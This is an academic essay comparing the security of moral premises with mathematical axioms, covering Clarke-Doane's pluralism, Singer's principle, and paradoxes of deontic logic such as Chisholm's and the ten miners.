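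Jonas denies that moral realists can respond in the same way. She defines moral realism as the view that some moral statements are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Her example is a disagreement over whether people who murder for pleasure should be executed or imprisoned for life. A pluralist would have to say that each answer is true in a different "moral universe". If a moral universe is a culture's set of values, then moral truth depends on attitudes, and the view is no longer realism. If it is a consistent set of objective moral facts, Jonas says, realism implies that only one such set is correct.

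The second half of this argument is weak, because a moral pluralist denies it. People who believe in a single universe of sets could dismiss Hamkins in the same way. Jonas has a better argument, which is that people use moral talk to decide how to act, and they can't act on two incompatible answers at once. A state can't both execute a prisoner and spare him, whereas set theorists can study some universes where CH is true and others where it is false.

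Jonas was responding to papers from 2012 and 2014 in which Clarke-Doane argued that moral beliefs are no worse off than mathematical ones, partly because mathematicians disagree about axioms too. In his 2020 book *Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane takes pluralism much further. He allows that there could be many moral-like concepts, such as *ought* and a rival *ought\**, each with its own facts. It could then be true that someone ought to keep a promise and that they ought\* to break it. This would settle the moral question as easily as the multiverse settles CH, but the person would still have to decide whether to keep the promise. Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of what to do stays open even when all the moral facts are fixed, and so is not a question about facts.

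### One ventilator, two patients

Suppose two doctors, Amara and Tom, have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A man of 70 arrived first and would probably live another ten years. A woman of 30 arrived an hour later and would probably live another fifty. Amara thinks the ventilator should go to whoever would gain the most years, and Tom thinks it should go to whoever came first. They agree on all the medical facts, neither principle contradicts itself, and hospital rules require them to decide together.

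A pluralist could tell Amara and Tom that they are both right. They ought to treat the woman by the years-gained "ought" and the man by the first-come "ought". Even if they both accept this, they still have only one ventilator, so Jonas is right that pluralism doesn't resolve this kind of dispute. The example shows that knowing both facts isn't enough to make the decision, which is Clarke-Doane's point. It doesn't show that moral pluralism is incoherent, since the two facts don't contradict each other.

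Amara might object that the pluralist has changed the subject. When she said they ought to treat the woman, she meant that this is what she and Tom should do, not that they ought to in some special years-gained sense. If there is a single fact about what they should do, she and Tom have an ordinary moral disagreement, and at least one of them is wrong. If there isn't, as Clarke-Doane thinks, they disagree about a decision rather than a fact. The example can't settle which is true, because Amara and Tom would go on arguing in the same way in either case.

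Two set theorists writing a textbook together may disagree about whether to assume CH, but they can print one theorem that begins "if CH is true" and another that begins "if Martin's Maximum is true", and leave the choice to the reader. Amara and Tom can't leave their choice open, because they have to decide who gets the ventilator. They could decide by following the hospital's policy or tossing a coin, but neither would establish whose principle is correct. Before tossing a coin, they would also have to agree that it is a fair way to decide who lives, and Amara may well think that it isn't.

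## Are moral premises less secure than mathematical axioms?

Neither Amara nor Tom can prove the principle they rely on, which is the trouble Rachels saw with ethics. Mathematical proofs start from unproved axioms too, but Clarke-Doane thinks Rachels may also have meant that if the axioms are self-evident, a proof from them shows that the theorem is true, while ethics may have no premises that could do this for a moral conclusion.

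### Are the axioms self-evident?

A few mathematical axioms are nearly self-evident. Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, grants that it is hard to deny that sets with the same elements are equal, or that any two sets form a further set. But these two axioms don't guarantee that there are any sets. Set theory starts with the axiom of infinity, and he sees little point in calling it self-evident that something infinite exists.

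Replacement requires more. The infinite sizes can be listed in order, starting with ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ and continuing past all the finite positions. We can then form a sequence from ℵ₀, the size at position ℵ₀ in the list, the size at *that* position, and so on. Replacement implies that there is something larger than every size in this sequence. Boolos, who had once argued for adopting replacement, later wrote that the first such thing "probably doesn't exist". Clarke-Doane argues that people who accept the axiom do so because it implies more modest claims that they find plausible, such as the existence of the ordinal ω + ω, the length of two copies of the natural numbers placed end to end.

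Other standard principles have had able critics. Boolos thought a reasonable person could deny that every set has a set of all its subsets. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle at the base of calculus, that any non-empty collection of real numbers with an upper bound has a *least* upper bound. (The least upper bound of the numbers whose square is less than 2 is √2.) Weyl held that a definition may not refer to a collection containing the thing it defines, but the usual definition picks the least upper bound out of the collection of all upper bounds. Nelson's doubts about induction had a similar source. The logician Harvey Friedman has met people who question whether 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, exists.

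Blaming philosophy for these people's views would not set mathematics apart from ethics, because philosophical and religious commitments shape moral beliefs too. Ash and Clarke-Doane doubt that anyone knows which intuitions people would have without such commitments. Only people who deny that there are any mathematical truths reject claims like 1 + 1 = 2, but ethics has claims of this kind too, such as that burning babies for fun is wrong. Clarke-Doane thinks such claims don't help much in either field, because they are weak enough to fit almost any theory. Nelson, for example, could accept 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject induction.

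### Two kinds of widespread disagreement

Perhaps a self-evident claim needs only general agreement, and moral claims lack it because moral disagreement is so widespread. Clarke-Doane separates two things this could mean:

1. People disagree about many *kinds of statement* in the subject.
2. Many *pairs of people* disagree about some statement in the subject.

Mathematical disputes range from set theory down to arithmetic. To judge how widespread a dispute is, Clarke-Doane counts only people who have an opinion on it. Few people argue about the axiom of replacement, but most have no opinion on it. If five of the ten people who understand a statement reject it, the statement has no better claim to be self-evident than one that divides a whole country in half. He also notes that religion and personal interest influence many moral disputes but few mathematical ones, which makes mathematical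 disputes harder to explain away.

His evidence for the second kind is weaker than for the first. Much of it consists of quotations from individual critics, and the dispute over V = Ultimate-L is about an addition to ZFC, not ZFC itself. Ash and Clarke-Doane answer that counting how many mathematicians accept an axiom proves little, because many accept it only because it is standard, and set theorists' intuitions often seem to depend on where and with whom they studied. But this is as much a reason to discount the dissenters as the majority.

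### Reflective equilibrium

If people don't simply see that axioms are true, they need some other way to judge them. Clarke-Doane thinks set theorists use *reflective equilibrium*, the method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous in ethics. A person starts with particular judgements, looks for general principles that fit them, and revises whichever seems weaker until the two agree.

Ash and Clarke-Doane use the axiom of choice as an example. The axiom implies the plausible claim that of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other, but it also implies Banach and Tarski's theorem that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. A mathematician can reject the axiom, weaken it to dependent choice, or keep it and give up some intuitions about space. The proof of the theorem shows that the axiom conflicts with those intuitions,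 but it doesn't settle which to give up.

Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had already stated a demanding version of the method, quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*. They held that an axiom should imply many nearly certain statements, that there should be no equally plausible way for those statements to be true if the axiom were false, and that the axiom should imply nothing that is probably false.

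Sharing a method doesn't make two subjects equally secure. Reflective equilibrium can't be much better than the judgements that go into it.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

Some moral philosophers have held out for self-evidence. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, set four conditions for a moral axiom:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, so that nobody is mistaking a strong feeling or a familiar custom for an insight.
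3. It is consistent with the other propositions that seem self-evident.
4. Other competent judges don't deny it. If one does, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in their mind than in mine, I should suspend judgement.

Sidgwick thought most everyday moral rules failed his conditions for self-evidence. For example, people agree that promises are binding, but disagree about promises obtained by fraud or made to someone who has since died. He kept a few principles, including that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". But he found it about as evident that it is rational for people to pursue their own good, and he ended *The Methods of Ethics* unable to reconcile the two. He therefore had as much trouble with his third condition, that the principles be consistent with each other, as with his fourth, that people agree on them.

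Mathematical axioms would also have difficulty meeting Sidgwick's conditions. A mathematician who applied the fourth condition in 1905, after reading the five letters about Zermelo's proof, would have suspended judgement on the axiom of choice. Mathematicians came to accept the axiom largely because of what they could prove with it, and Sidgwick's conditions don't take that into account.

### No agreed foundation

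In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), the philosopher Brian Leiter develops an argument he finds in Nietzsche. For more than two thousand years, intelligent people with time to think have built moral systems on incompatible foundations. Each system has arguments that satisfy its supporters, and lifelong Kantians don't become utilitarians. If there were moral facts, Leiter would expect some convergence by now. He thinks a better explanation is that there are no moral facts, and that philosophers accept premises that suit their psychological needs. Mathematicians and scientists from different cultures do agree on central claims, and Leiter calls this contrast with ethics a large difference, but one of degree.

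Ralph Wedgwood, another philosopher, replied on the National Humanities Center site that moral philosophers hardly disagree about concrete cases. They all think people should normally keep promises, avoid lying and killing, and help those in need. He also doubts that they firmly believe the theories they defend. Someone who gives three theories probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% may spend a career defending the third while thinking it is probably false.

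In an earlier blog exchange with Clarke-Doane, Leiter (2009) said that set theorists seemed to have resolved many foundational questions since the 1870s, and asked whether moral philosophers had resolved even one about right action. Clarke-Doane answered that set theorists had mostly learned which claims follow from, contradict or are independent of others. Philosophers could learn all of that about moral theories and still not know which theory is true.

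He is right about that, but the answer doesn't explain Wedgwood's pattern or its mathematical counterpart. In both subjects, people agree on many mid-level claims but disagree about the more basic premises beneath them. How secure those premises are depends partly on how much support the mid-level claims can give them.

### Does science support the axioms?

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that mathematics has a kind of support that ethics lacks. Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it. Nobody seems to need a moral principle to explain an observation.

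Clarke-Doane largely accepts the second half of Harman's argument. Some philosophers say that the injustice of slavery helps explain the rise of abolitionism, but he thinks such explanations add little to the obvious non-moral ones. He disputes the first half. The philosopher Hartry Field has tried to restate physics without referring to numbers. Physicists also treat mathematical objects differently from physical ones, demanding evidence for a new particle but using any function they find convenient. And even if Harman is right, his argument covers only the mathematics that science needs, which almost certainly doesn't include the axiom of replacement. W. V. Quine, who helped devise the argument, dismissed the highest reaches of set theory as recreation.

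This leaves arithmetic and much of calculus with support that no moral principle has. It gives the most disputed axioms little or none.

Another puzzle is how people's beliefs could come to match the facts. This is harder to explain for mathematics, because numbers have no effect on anyone, while moral claims are about people and actions, which do have effects. Clarke-Doane compares being morally wrong with being a restaurant. Physics needs neither property, yet nobody thinks it impossible to explain how people recognise restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring because people agree less readily about what makes an action wrong than about what makes a building a restaurant.

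### Arguments that run backwards

Gill criticizes a line of writers from Locke and Samuel Clarke to Clarke-Doane. He accepts that ethics and mathematics are analogous in some ways, but he thinks the disanalogies matter more, so the standing of mathematics doesn't carry over to ethics. In a 2007 article he had observed that mathematicians do disagree in advanced work, because their job is to prove or disprove contested theorems. Clarke-Doane objects that a dispute a proof can settle is only about what follows from what. The objection is correct, but if those disputes are about logic, then mathematicians have a way to end nearly all the disputes they actually work on, which moral philosophers lack.

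The cryptographer Wei Dai argues in *Morality Isn't Logical* that a verified proof in a consistent system rules out any proof of the opposite. People often reverse moral arguments, however, and might reach quite different conclusions if they met the same arguments in another order or mood. For all anyone knows, Dai writes, a person reasoning about fairness is taking a random walk. Dai was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged*, which compares moral standards to numbers, as when the product of two apples and three apples is 6 although there is no 6 on the table.

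A reader who is sure that people needn't give as much as Singer's argument requires can accept its logic and conclude that his principle is false. Mathematicians can also reverse an argument in this way, and some did reject the axiom of choice because it implies that a ball can be divided and reassembled into two balls of the same size. But they seldom need to, because few theorems seem more doubtful to them than the axioms.

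One commenter replied that the Pythagoreans quarrelled over irrational numbers, but that their carelessness didn't make it impossible to reason carefully about numbers. Dai agreed that careful moral reasoning might be possible, and claimed only that nobody yet knows how to do it. When asked for another subject that might resist careful reasoning, Dai suggested the question of which sets really exist. So Dai contrasts ethics with proof, and groups the choice of axioms with ethics.

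### Is agreement about theorems like agreement about chess?

Mathematicians agree on a vast body of theorems, whatever they think of the axioms. Ash and Clarke-Doane say this practical agreement is almost unique among academic subjects. They compare it to chess, where players agree about the legal moves without sharing any theory of the world. A mathematician can likewise agree that a theorem follows from ZFC without believing ZFC.

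Theorems are more secure than the comparison with chess suggests. Changing how the knight moves would make most of what players know about openings useless, but many theorems survive a change of axioms. Gödel's work on the constructible sets shows that any statement of arithmetic provable in standard set theory with the axiom of choice is also provable without it, and Weyl rebuilt a good part of calculus without the principle he rejected. So one can be confident of such theorems without first deciding who is right about the axioms.

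Moral agreement also survives a change of theory, as Wedgwood's examples show, but it doesn't grow the way mathematical agreement does. When a mathematician proves something surprising, colleagues who check the proof add the result to what they know, but moral philosophers didn't all accept the surprising conclusion of the valid argument Singer published.

### Two replies in defence of ethics

*On the Parallel Between Mathematics and Morals* (Franklin 2004) defends the older view that people can know the first principles of mathematics and ethics by understanding them. Two rows of three dots are also three columns of two, so anyone who looks can see why 2 × 3 = 3 × 2. Franklin thinks people grasp the value of a human life in a similar way, by considering their own, and he derives the rest of ethics from the equal worth of persons.

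Franklin isn't troubled by moral differences between societies. He attributes some to applying the same principle in different circumstances, just as the same physical laws give Mercury and the Moon different orbits. He attributes others to mistakes that later generations can explain. For example, many societies have forbidden lying but allowed lies to slaves, although being a slave has no bearing on a person's worth. He grants that emotion teaches people about morality but not about arithmetic, and that mathematics has child prodigies while moral philosophy has none.

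The dots are convincing partly because anyone who doubts the result can count them, but no one can check equal worth by counting. Equal worth also leaves a lot open, as Franklin admits. Singer and John Arthur could both accept it and still disagree about whether people may put their own interests first.

Clarke-Doane's reply has changed over time. In *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*, he makes the similarity between moral premises and mathematical axioms depend on there being one correct set theory, since a pluralist about sets only has to worry about consistency. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, still holds that mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than moral ones. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, points out that Clarke-Doane once doubted whether believers in moral facts had to explain how anyone could know them. Clarke-Doane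 now allows that they may have to, but doubts that they can do it by appealing to many universes.

### Singer's principle and the five tests

The five tests that mathematicians use on axioms give mixed results for Singer's principle that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

One test of an axiom is whether it fits the concept it describes. A similar test applies to moral principles, and Singer's principle does about as well on it as the axiom of replacement does on the mathematical one. The concept of badness arguably guarantees that people have some reason to prevent what is bad, but not that they have a duty to. Someone who calls a large donation admirable but optional may be wrong, but isn't misusing the word "ought".

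Moral premises can also be tested by whether they imply judgments people already accept. Singer's principle implies that the passer-by ought to wade into the pond and that someone who sees a car crash ought to call an ambulance, but so does the rule that people ought to rescue anyone nearby when doing so requires little sacrifice. Russell and Whitehead required that no equally plausible alternative explain the same results. To meet that requirement, Singer has to argue separately that distance doesn't matter. His principle also has consequences that many people reject. If a mother can pay either for her daughter's piano lessons or for treatment that would save a stranger's child, the principle requires her to pay for the treatment. She would have to change how she lives, whereas mathematicians who accepted the Banach–Tarski theorem only had to change their minds about volume. This gives her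 a motive for rejecting the principle that has nothing to do with whether it is true.

Fruitfulness carries over less well from mathematics to ethics as a reason to accept a premise. The principle answers several open questions, including whether people owe less when others could also help, and it replaces separate duties of rescue and charity with one. But a rule that nobody owes strangers anything answers the same questions just as simply. Mathematicians face this problem with the axiom that every set is constructible, which also settles many questions. They can partly avoid it when an axiom shortens the proof of a result already proved without that axiom, because the older proof confirms the result. Moral principles rarely have such independent confirmation.

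Singer's principle does best on independent support, at least in its weaker form. T. M. Scanlon, who rejects utilitarianism, judges moral rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. In 1998 he argued that this test supports a duty to prevent something very bad when the sacrifice is slight or even moderate, which is close to Singer's weaker version. The match is looser than the one between games and large cardinals, where set theorists proved exact implications. It may also be less independent, since Singer and Scanlon grew up with many of the same moral ideas. Scanlon's argument also doesn't support the stronger version, which demands so much.

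That leaves consistency. Suppose two children are drowning and the passer-by can reach only one. Saving either child means letting the other die, which is a comparable loss, so the principle doesn't require her to save either one in particular. It requires only that she not let both drown, which she can do. Gödel showed that the axiom of choice is consistent with the other axioms of set theory if those axioms are themselves consistent, but ethics has no agreed list of other axioms, so a philosopher can only check the principle against what a particular person believes. For example, it contradicts the view that people may spend their earnings as they please, and anyone who holds both has to give one up.

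### What plays the part of accepted theorems?

These results depend heavily on the second test, and so on judgements about cases like the pond, which are the nearest thing ethics has to accepted theorems. Dai suspects that such judgements change with a person's mood, which would make them useless for testing anything. That seems unlikely for the clearest ones. Whatever their mood, people would reject a principle that allowed burning babies for fun, so the clearest judgements rule out a great many principles.

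Lasting agreement on a moral judgement doesn't show that it is correct, though. For centuries many educated people thought slavery acceptable, and a philosopher who tested the equal worth of persons against that judgement would have wrongly rejected the principle. Reflective equilibrium allows for such mistakes, because a good principle can overturn a judgement. But this means that moral judgements are not a fixed standard, as the theorems of arithmetic are. Mathematicians have given up intuitions about volume to keep the axiom of choice, but they would reject any axiom that contradicted 7 + 5 = 12.

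The moral judgements people hold most firmly help least in choosing between serious rival principles. Singer's two principles and the rule about nearby rescues all imply that the passer-by should save the child in the pond. To choose between them, people need judgements about distant strangers, piano lessons and how much is enough, and they disagree about these. Accepted theorems don't decide between V = Ultimate-L and Martin's Maximum either, but the questions they leave open are about infinite sets, and most mathematicians never need to answer them. In ethics, agreement ends somewhere between helping a child in a pond and helping a child in another country.

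## Is there a logic of "ought" in which arguments can be checked?

According to the second step of the no-gap argument, people can at least check whether moral arguments are valid. To do that, they need rules for reasoning with "ought", just as they need rules for "all" and "if". *Deontic logic* is the study of such rules. It became a separate field after the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a system in 1951, and logicians have since proposed many others without settling on one.

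### Standard deontic logic

Most of the others are reactions to *standard deontic logic*, which adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O(p) means that it ought to be the case that p. In what follows, ¬p means "not p" and p → q means "if p then q". Logicians count p → q as false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives two axioms and a rule for O:

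1. O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional ought to hold, and its first half ought to hold, then so ought its second half.
2. O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
3. If logic proves p, it also proves O(p).

Logicians usually explain O in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The ideal worlds are those in which everyone does everything they ought to do. O(p) is true if p is true in every ideal world. The second axiom then holds because there is at least one ideal world, and p can't be both true and false in it. The third line makes it obligatory that it either rains or doesn't, which sounds silly, but most logicians tolerate this because it is convenient.

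Together, the first axiom and the rule imply a principle called *inheritance*: if q follows logically from p, then O(q) follows from O(p). This principle causes the oldest of the field's paradoxes, which Alf Ross published in 1941:

1. You ought to post the letter.
2. If you post the letter, then you post it or burn it. (This is a truth of logic.)
3. So you ought to post the letter or burn it.

Someone who burns the letter has done what line 3 requires, and might claim to have got at least one thing right. Defenders of inheritance reply that line 3 is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that the letter should be posted would say something so much weaker. This reply seems good, since burning the letter still violates line 1. Other logicians reject inheritance, but they then have to explain why someone who ought to buy a stamp and post the letter ought to buy a stamp.

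### Jones and his neighbours

Roderick Chisholm's paradox, from 1963, did more damage. Let g mean that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and t that he tells them he is coming:

1. Jones ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
4. He doesn't go: ¬g.
5. So he ought to tell them, by the first axiom and lines 1 and 2: O(t).
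6. He also ought not to tell them, by lines 3 and 4: O(¬t).
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict the second axiom.

The first four lines describe an ordinary situation, and there is nothing contradictory about it. One might suspect the translation, because O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3. Making the two lines alike removes the contradiction, but then one of them becomes redundant:

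- If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if he doesn't go" is true there. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he *does* tell them.
- If line 2 becomes g → O(t), it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first half is true. So does g → O(¬t).

In English, none of the four sentences follows from the others. Nearly everyone now agrees that standard deontic logic can't express line 3. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use the paradox to show students why they need a different logic.

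James Forrester's version, from 1984, is nastier:

1. Doe ought not to kill his mother.
2. If Doe kills her, he ought to kill her gently.
3. Doe kills her.
4. So he ought to kill her gently.
5. Killing her gently entails killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her.
6. Lines 1 and 5 contradict the second axiom.

### Obligations with conditions

The most common repair treats conditional obligation as a notion of its own, written O(q/p), which means that q ought to be the case given p. In an early version by Bengt Hansson, worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Chisholm's sentences are then consistent, because Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best worlds, but doesn't tell them in the best of the worlds where he stays at home.

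Jones still needs to know what to do. Two ways of getting an unconditional obligation out of a conditional one look reasonable:

- *Factual detachment* goes from p and O(q/p) to O(q).
- *Deontic detachment* goes from O(p) and O(q/p) to O(q).

A logic that allows both factual and deontic detachment brings back the contradiction. Jones isn't going, so by factual detachment he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is. But he ought to go, so by deontic detachment he ought to tell them.

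Hansson's ranking allows only deontic detachment, so it implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even as he settles down at home, which is poor advice. Logicians who take this approach often add a restricted form of factual detachment, for cases where p is settled and nobody can change it. Jones then ought to go, and to tell his neighbours he is coming, while he can still catch the last bus, but once it has gone he ought not to tell them that.

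The other camp keeps factual detachment and holds that Jones's duty to tell applied only in ideal circumstances. This handles Jones's case well, but it has a bad result in Doe's: if Doe is going to kill his mother, he acquires a real obligation to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) describes logics by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that have one operator for what ought ideally to happen and another for what ought to happen after a violation.

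### New faults in 2026

Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, put the paradoxes in the past tense, on the grounds that a rich enough formal language can solve them. That now looks too optimistic. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd conclusion from three axioms of Carmo and Jones's 2022 system. A student sits an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F:

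1. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. What is obligatory in a situation depends only on the outcomes possible in it. So in each of these two situations, the grade ought to be "A or C".
3. Anything obligatory in both situations is obligatory in the wider one that combines them. So given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
4. An obligation survives a narrowing of the options if it is still possible to meet it. So given B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
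5. A is no longer possible, so the grade ought to be C.

A student who misses an A therefore ought to get a C, even if they could still get a B. The mistake seems to be in step 4, because "A or C" was a sensible target only while an A was available. That step is invalid under Hansson's ranking, since B is the best of B, C and D.

Kjos-Hanssen also revisited the strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system. With finitely many possible worlds, it allows at most one forbidden world, and the only real obligation it allows is to avoid that world, so it can't represent a morality that forbids two different outcomes. Kjos-Hanssen checked these results in Lean, but a proof checker could not have shown Carmo and Jones that their axioms were bad; somebody had to derive the "C" and notice that it was absurd.

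Exceptions are the other open problem. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) divides the field into systems that rank worlds, which handle violations like Jones's well, and systems that use an explicit list of norms, which handle exceptions well. In John Horty's example from etiquette, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but you ought to if you are served asparagus. In a system that ranks worlds, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and everybody does in the best worlds where asparagus is served. So no asparagus is served in the best worlds, which implies that you ought not to be served any.

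Parent avoids this by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are, and by not counting it as a violation when someone follows the more specific rule. The resulting logic also lets people withdraw conclusions when they add a rule. By itself, the rule about fingers implies that you shouldn't eat asparagus with your fingers, but adding the rule about asparagus cancels that conclusion.

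In ordinary logic, a valid argument stays valid whatever premises anyone adds, so a checker can look at the argument by itself, but in a logic like Parent's, a checker needs the complete list of relevant rules. Such a list can be compiled for rules of etiquette or a tax code, but nobody has one for morality.

Other recent systems change the role of obligations in an argument. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats them as constraints that exclude outcomes rather than as premises for further conclusions, which avoids Chisholm's contradiction. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires a derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. For example, a manager ought to review the budget when no facts are assumed, but given that she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it.

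### Ten miners

Even the most basic rule for "if" is disputed. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, describe ten miners who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B as floodwater approaches. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one.

| What the rescuers do | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B |
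|---|---|---|
| Sandbag A | 10 | 0 |
| Sandbag B | 0 | 10 |
| Leave both open | 9 | 9 |

If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one of them saves five miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine for certain. So the first line below seems right, and so do the next three:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
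4. They are in one of the two shafts.
5. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

Line 5 follows from lines 2 to 4 by taking each shaft in turn and applying *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and P to Q, but it is incompatible with line 1. More strangely, a shorter argument seems to let the rescuers work out where the miners are from what the rescuers ought to do. We ought to block neither shaft, so it isn't true that we ought to block A. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A. So they aren't in A.

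One could reject line 1 by saying that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. But the rescuers know that blocking neither shaft isn't the best choice given all the facts, so this kind of "ought" can't guide them. One could instead reject lines 2 and 3 by saying that what the rescuers ought to do depends only on what they know. But then an adviser who has seen the miners enter shaft A and says "No, you ought to block A" isn't disagreeing with them. Splitting "ought" into two senses has the same defect, because the adviser and the rescuers would be using the word differently.

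Reading line 2 as the conditional obligation O(block A/miners in A) blocks the argument. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this turns "if … ought" into an idiom, and it would be a miracle if every known language had the same idiom. They conclude that modus ponens isn't valid for English conditionals. On their account, we interpret "if the miners are in A" by adding that to what we know and then working out what we ought to do. The miners may be in A without our knowing it, and then what we ought to do now isn't what we ought to do given that extra knowledge. They also prove that modus ponens is safe in two common situations: when we already know the first half of the conditional, and (with a condition on the first half) when the second half doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

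Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that solving the paradox doesn't require giving up modus ponens. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports fairly broad agreement that the right account of logical consequence avoids the problem. One such account calls an argument valid if anyone whose information supports the premises has information that supports the conclusion. Modus ponens passes this test, since rescuers who have learnt that the miners are in A ought to block A. The argument about the miners still fails, because the rescuers' information supports line 4 without supporting either half of it. But on this account, reasoning by cases and proof by contradiction are no longer reliable when the conclusion depends on what people know. Charlow isn't satisfied and offers a new counterexample, arguing that if modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking.

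### From "is" to "ought"

Perhaps logic could help with moral premises more directly, by deriving them from facts. Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the rule that this is impossible, because no "ought" follows from an "is". In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that the rule is false. Let T be "tea drinking is common in England" and S be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot":

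1. "T or S" follows from T.
2. If "T or S" is a moral statement, then a moral statement follows from a factual one.
3. If "T or S" is not a moral statement, then S, which certainly is one, follows from two statements that aren't: "T or S" and "not T".
4. Either way, a moral statement follows from non-moral ones.

The argument is valid, but it won't help anyone establish a moral premise. Someone who believes "T or S" only because of T can't then add "not T". *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy* concludes that Prior's examples show only that some statements mix moral and factual content, not that moral facts are entangled with natural ones.

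Gillian Russell and Greg Restall repaired the rule by giving up the assumption that every statement is either moral or factual. On their approach, a statement is descriptive if changing the norms alone never affects whether it is true. It is normative if, whenever it is true, some change in the norms alone would make it false. "T or S" is neither, because it is true whatever the norms are while tea is popular, but its truth would depend on the norms if tea went out of fashion. The repaired rule is that no normative statement follows from consistent descriptive ones. The proof starts from a case where the descriptive premises are all true. If the normative conclusion is false in that case, it doesn't follow from them. If it is true, some change in the norms alone would make it false and leave the premises true, so it doesn't follow then either.

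Woods and Maguire object in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* that such repairs interfere with real debates about what ethics is. For example, some philosophers think that "you ought to do it" just means "it would produce the most happiness". The proof assumes that the norms can change while the facts about happiness stay the same, which these philosophers would deny.

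### Choosing a logic can be a moral choice

The same complaint applies to deontic logic in general. Suppose I promise one friend to meet Jones and promise another not to. Many people think I then have two obligations and will do wrong whatever happens. In standard deontic logic this is a contradiction, because of the second axiom. Dropping that axiom isn't enough:

1. I ought to meet Jones, and I ought not to meet Jones.
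2. So I ought to both meet him and not meet him. (This follows from the first axiom and the rule.)
3. Everything follows from a contradiction, so by inheritance I ought to do anything at all, including robbing a bank.

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, the starting point for *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), tolerates such conflicts by not allowing step 2. The drawback is that if I ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if I visit him I give him a letter, it no longer follows that I ought to give him the letter.

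Inheritance also rules out one position in a moral dispute. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of a man invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. It would be best if he accepted and behaved himself, worse if he declined, and worst if he accepted and behaved badly. He could behave himself, but if he accepted, he wouldn't. *Actualists* judge each act by what would result from it. They can say that he ought to accept-and-behave, since that would turn out best, but that it isn't true that he ought to accept, since that would turn out worst. By inheritance, the first claim implies that he ought to accept, which contradicts the second. A checker running standard deontic logic would therefore report a logical error in a respectable moral theory.

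In 1973 Bas van Fraassen argued that deontic logic shouldn't exclude any tenable ethical position, including the view that some moral conflicts have no resolution. Innala thinks this demand is too strong, because other philosophical logics can't meet it either. For instance, anyone building a logic of time has to decide whether time is linear. Nair also rejects neutrality, and thinks that deontic logic and ethics should be judged by the same evidence. Innala and Nair seem to be right, but if so, a moral philosopher who disputes an inference may be making a moral claim, which no checker can settle. The second step of the no-gap argument is therefore too generous, because people can check a moral argument for validity only after they have agreed on a logic.

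### How much logic does a moral argument need?

Fortunately, many moral arguments don't need deontic logic at all. Singer's principle applies to every act that prevents something bad at no comparable cost. Giving to famine relief is such an act, so people ought to do it. "Ought to be done" works in this argument like any other description of an act, such as "takes ten minutes", and the only rules required are the ones for "every" and "if". Amara's argument for giving the ventilator to the younger patient is just as simple. Every logic discussed so far that keeps modus ponens allows both arguments, and Kolodny and MacFarlane allow them too when the facts are known. (Donors often don't know which gift will save a life, so the miners aren't entirely irrelevant to Singer.)

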